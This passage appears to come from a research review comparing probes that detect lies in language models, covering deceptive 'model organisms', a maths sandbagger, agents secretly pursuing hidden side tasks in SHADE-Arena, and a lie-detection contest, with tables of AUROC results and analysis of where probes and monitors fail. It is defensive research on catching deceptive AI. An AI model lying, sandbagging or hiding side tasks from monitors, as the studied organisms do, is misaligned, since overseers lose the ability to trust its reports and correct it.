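| Self-promotion | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Maths sandbagger | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.93 |
| User is female | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| User is male | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
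| Bird Labs | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The axial probe scored between 90.4% and 99.7% on five of the eight, but its median of 90.8% was slightly below the 91.3% median for self-report. On this test, the researchers learned little from the activations that they couldn't have learned from the model's own answer probabilities. A developer who can run a probe can also read those probabilities, so any claim for the probe should include this comparison.

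A detector with a high AUROC can still miss many lies. With thresholds set for each organism to flag 2% of its honest denials, the axial probe caught a median of 40% of lies and self-report caught 39%. The two methods differed much more on some individual organisms. The probe caught 42% of the lies about contextual optimism and self-report caught 7%, but on the organism that assumes the user is female, the probe caught 48% and self-report caught 74%.

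The result for the maths sandbagger rose from 63% to 93% when the conversation began with a maths question and the organism's own deliberately poor answer. *Telling FIBS* takes the rise as evidence about what the model believes, but the probes may instead have responded to a contradiction between the lie and the transcript. They had trained on lies of that kind, and in the new condition every lie followed a bad answer, while the honest denials followed a question on another subject. Scoring the same denials after a bad answer written by someone else would help to distinguish these explanations.

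#### Agents and political questions

*Telling FIBS* also tested its probes on agents that pursued a hidden side task in SHADE-Arena, a set of simulated office and banking jobs. The strongest probe reached an AUROC of 0.987, against 0.977 for the strongest monitor that read only the agent's visible actions. A system prompt had told the agent to hide the side task, so that instruction could account for part of the probe's score. The test guards against this by counting the steps before the misconduct began as honest, even though the agent already had the instruction.

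The published step counts can be used to estimate the score of a probe that detects only the instruction. Of the Kimi K3 agent's honest steps, 9,482 came from runs without the instruction and 3,915 from runs with it. Such a probe would score every deceptive step above the first group and equal to the second, for an AUROC of about 0.85 over the pooled steps. The axial probe did clearly better, at 0.98, but the linear probe scored 0.89, so most of its success could come from detecting the instruction.

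Another test used lies that developers, rather than researchers, had trained into their models. Models from China sometimes repeat the government's position on sensitive subjects and sometimes answer truthfully. On 90 questions about such subjects, contrast scores from every probe, including the linear one, reached at least 0.98 on all models except the smallest. The researchers kept only answers that a judge model rated as clearly deceptive or clearly truthful, which excluded 81% to 92% of each model's answers. Because the lies were false and the honest answers true, a probe that detected falsehood rather than deception would also have passed.

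Thresholds carried over less reliably than rankings. The researchers set each threshold to flag 5% of honest training transcripts and applied it to the score at "Yes". On Kimi K3, the axial probe flagged all the deceptive political answers and none of the honest ones, while the linear probe flagged 17% of the deceptive ones. In the test where an answer key pushes a model to switch its answer, the linear probe caught at most 42% of lies on any model without the reasoning. On the two models with the fewest active parameters, the axial probe and another non-linear probe flagged 20% to 97% of honest replies.

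### Why the two studies disagree

The headline figures of 0.52 and 90.8% are not comparable, because one is a balanced accuracy at a threshold set on unrelated text and the other is an AUROC. On AUROC alone, the difference shrinks to 0.75 against 0.91. The remaining difference has several possible sources:

| | Did-You-Lie probe (Cooney and colleagues) | *Telling FIBS* |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The organism's own answers about which country a city is in, each followed by "Did you lie?" | 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, mostly written by other models |
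| Probe | One layer, one token | Six layers, usually many tokens |
| Score | The model's actual yes or no | Contrast between a filled-in "Yes" and "No" |
| Honest examples | Answers to control questions, such as whether the model knows the user's age | Denials of goals the organism doesn't have |
| Lies kept | Those whose reasoning shows the secret | Those whose reasoning shows the secret |
| Base models | Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B | Qwen 3.6 27B |

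Both sets of results used nearly the same filter on lies, so the filter can't explain much of the disagreement, though it probably inflates both. *Telling FIBS* also removed honest denials that a reasoning monitor flagged as suspicious, which may have made the honest class easier to recognise.

*Telling FIBS* also ran a closer comparison, using honest answers to control questions. The probes read the denial itself, with the reasoning present and no added question. The axial probe's median AUROC was 0.94, and the Did-You-Lie probe's was 0.75. Linear probes trained on the FIBS data at one layer scored between 0.74 and 0.86, depending on the layer. Compared with the worst layer, all of the axial probe's improvement over the Did-You-Lie probe comes from its design. Compared with the best layer, about half does, but the researchers identified that layer using the test data, which a user couldn't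 do in advance.

With the added follow-up question, the linear probe's median was 0.90 and the axial probe's was 0.91. A more complex probe therefore helped a lot when applied directly to the denial, but hardly at all when used to compute a contrast score. This may be because the question concentrates the relevant information at one token, where a weighted sum can detect it. The matching format may also help, since about three quarters of the FIBS transcripts end with an answer to an added question.

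The effect of the training data is less clear. On sabotage, AUROC was still rising slowly at 153,000 training transcripts. The number of sources mattered much less than the number of transcripts. With 39,000 transcripts, using all 28 sources instead of 14 changed the mean AUROC by at most 0.005. This small difference seems to conflict with Kumar's finding that varied styles fixed a failing probe, but a single FIBS source may already be more varied than Kumar's neutral training set.

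### A contest on unfamiliar lies

Cadenza Labs and NDIF's *Aletheia's Quest* (2026) tested detectors on lies whose details the builders didn't know. NDIF is the National Deep Inference Fabric, a research service for studying the internals of large models. According to EleutherAI, 19 teams submitted detectors for three families of models, with 27 to 120 billion parameters, including fine-tuned versions. They could check their progress on two validation sets, Iris and Notus. These are the AUROCs for the organisers' own baselines and EleutherAI's entry:

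| Detector | Iris: Nemotron | Iris: Qwen | Iris: Gemma | Notus: Nemotron | Notus: Qwen | Notus: Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean probe | 0.475 | 0.950 | 0.812 | 0.548 | 0.617 | 0.464 |
| Follow-up probe | 0.479 | 0.989 | 0.753 | 0.507 | 0.480 | 0.583 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.491 | 0.854 | 0.338 | 0.507 | 0.495 | 0.705 |
| Judge reading only the text | 0.970 | 0.964 | 0.949 | 0.611 | 0.526 | 0.530 |
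| EleutherAI, with access to internals | 0.987 | 0.992 | 0.983 | 0.905 | 0.932 | 0.871 |

The baseline probes worked well on Qwen in Iris but performed close to chance on most of Notus, and follow-up questions did not fix this. The thresholds also failed here. The Did-You-Lie probe's AUROC of 0.854 on Qwen could have allowed a balanced accuracy of about 0.77, by the same calculation as before, but its actual balanced accuracy was 0.500.

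EleutherAI's strong entry relied little on linear probes. A small judge model answered the user's question from its own knowledge, then split the suspect model's reply into claims and assessed them. The entry combined this assessment with the suspect model's answer to a request to audit its own conversation. It used a linear probe only if the transcript involved tools and the judge found no claims to check. Access to internals raised the mean AUROC from 0.926 to 0.945. Another team, SAIN, reached about 0.97 on the last day. These are all validation scores, and the organisers had not yet announced the results on the hidden test data.

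A judge can tell lies from true statements better than chance even when their wording is identical. EleutherAI collected 60 trivia questions that Gemma 3 27B always answered correctly and 60 that it always got wrong, and paired each with the same reply, in which the model says it doesn't know the answer. Three judge models separated the false denials from the true ones with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76. Checking whether another model, Qwen 3.5 9B, could answer the question gave about 0.82. Models trained on similar text tend to know the same things, so a probe that separates identical denials may be responding to how easy the question is. Tests on denials of knowledge should therefore include the second model's ability to answer as a baseline.

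### What the successes mean for single tokens

The best results on new kinds of lie come from follow-up answers, contrast scores and the non-linear axial probe, which each produce one output per reply or step. None of these results shows that a linear probe's score is valid at an ordinary word, such as "empty" in "The safe was already empty".

The instructed-pairs probe scores every ordinary token, and it had larger losses from a frozen threshold than the other probe Cooney and colleagues tested. Its failures are also failures of the score averaged over a reply. Nobody has published its within-response AUROC on the organisms, so we don't know whether its per-token scores can still identify the false words in a denial when their average is useless.

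A follow-up probe can roughly locate a lie if the question names a claim. After a report with ten claims, an investigator could ask "Was it true that the safe was already empty?" and similar questions about the other nine, then compare the ten contrast scores. This narrows the lie down to a claim rather than a word, and takes two extra readings per claim. The method would need its own validation, because repeating a false claim in the question may itself change the score.

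A researcher could validate the per-token scores on a new kind of lie by freezing the probe's weights, marking the false words in lies of that kind that the model generated itself, and measuring the AUROC within each response. The same sentences in honest replies would serve as a control. Some of the marked lies should be ones the model told without being instructed to, because a probe that detects the instruction to lie rather than the lie could pass on every prompted set and still fail on the uninstructed lies that matter to an auditor.
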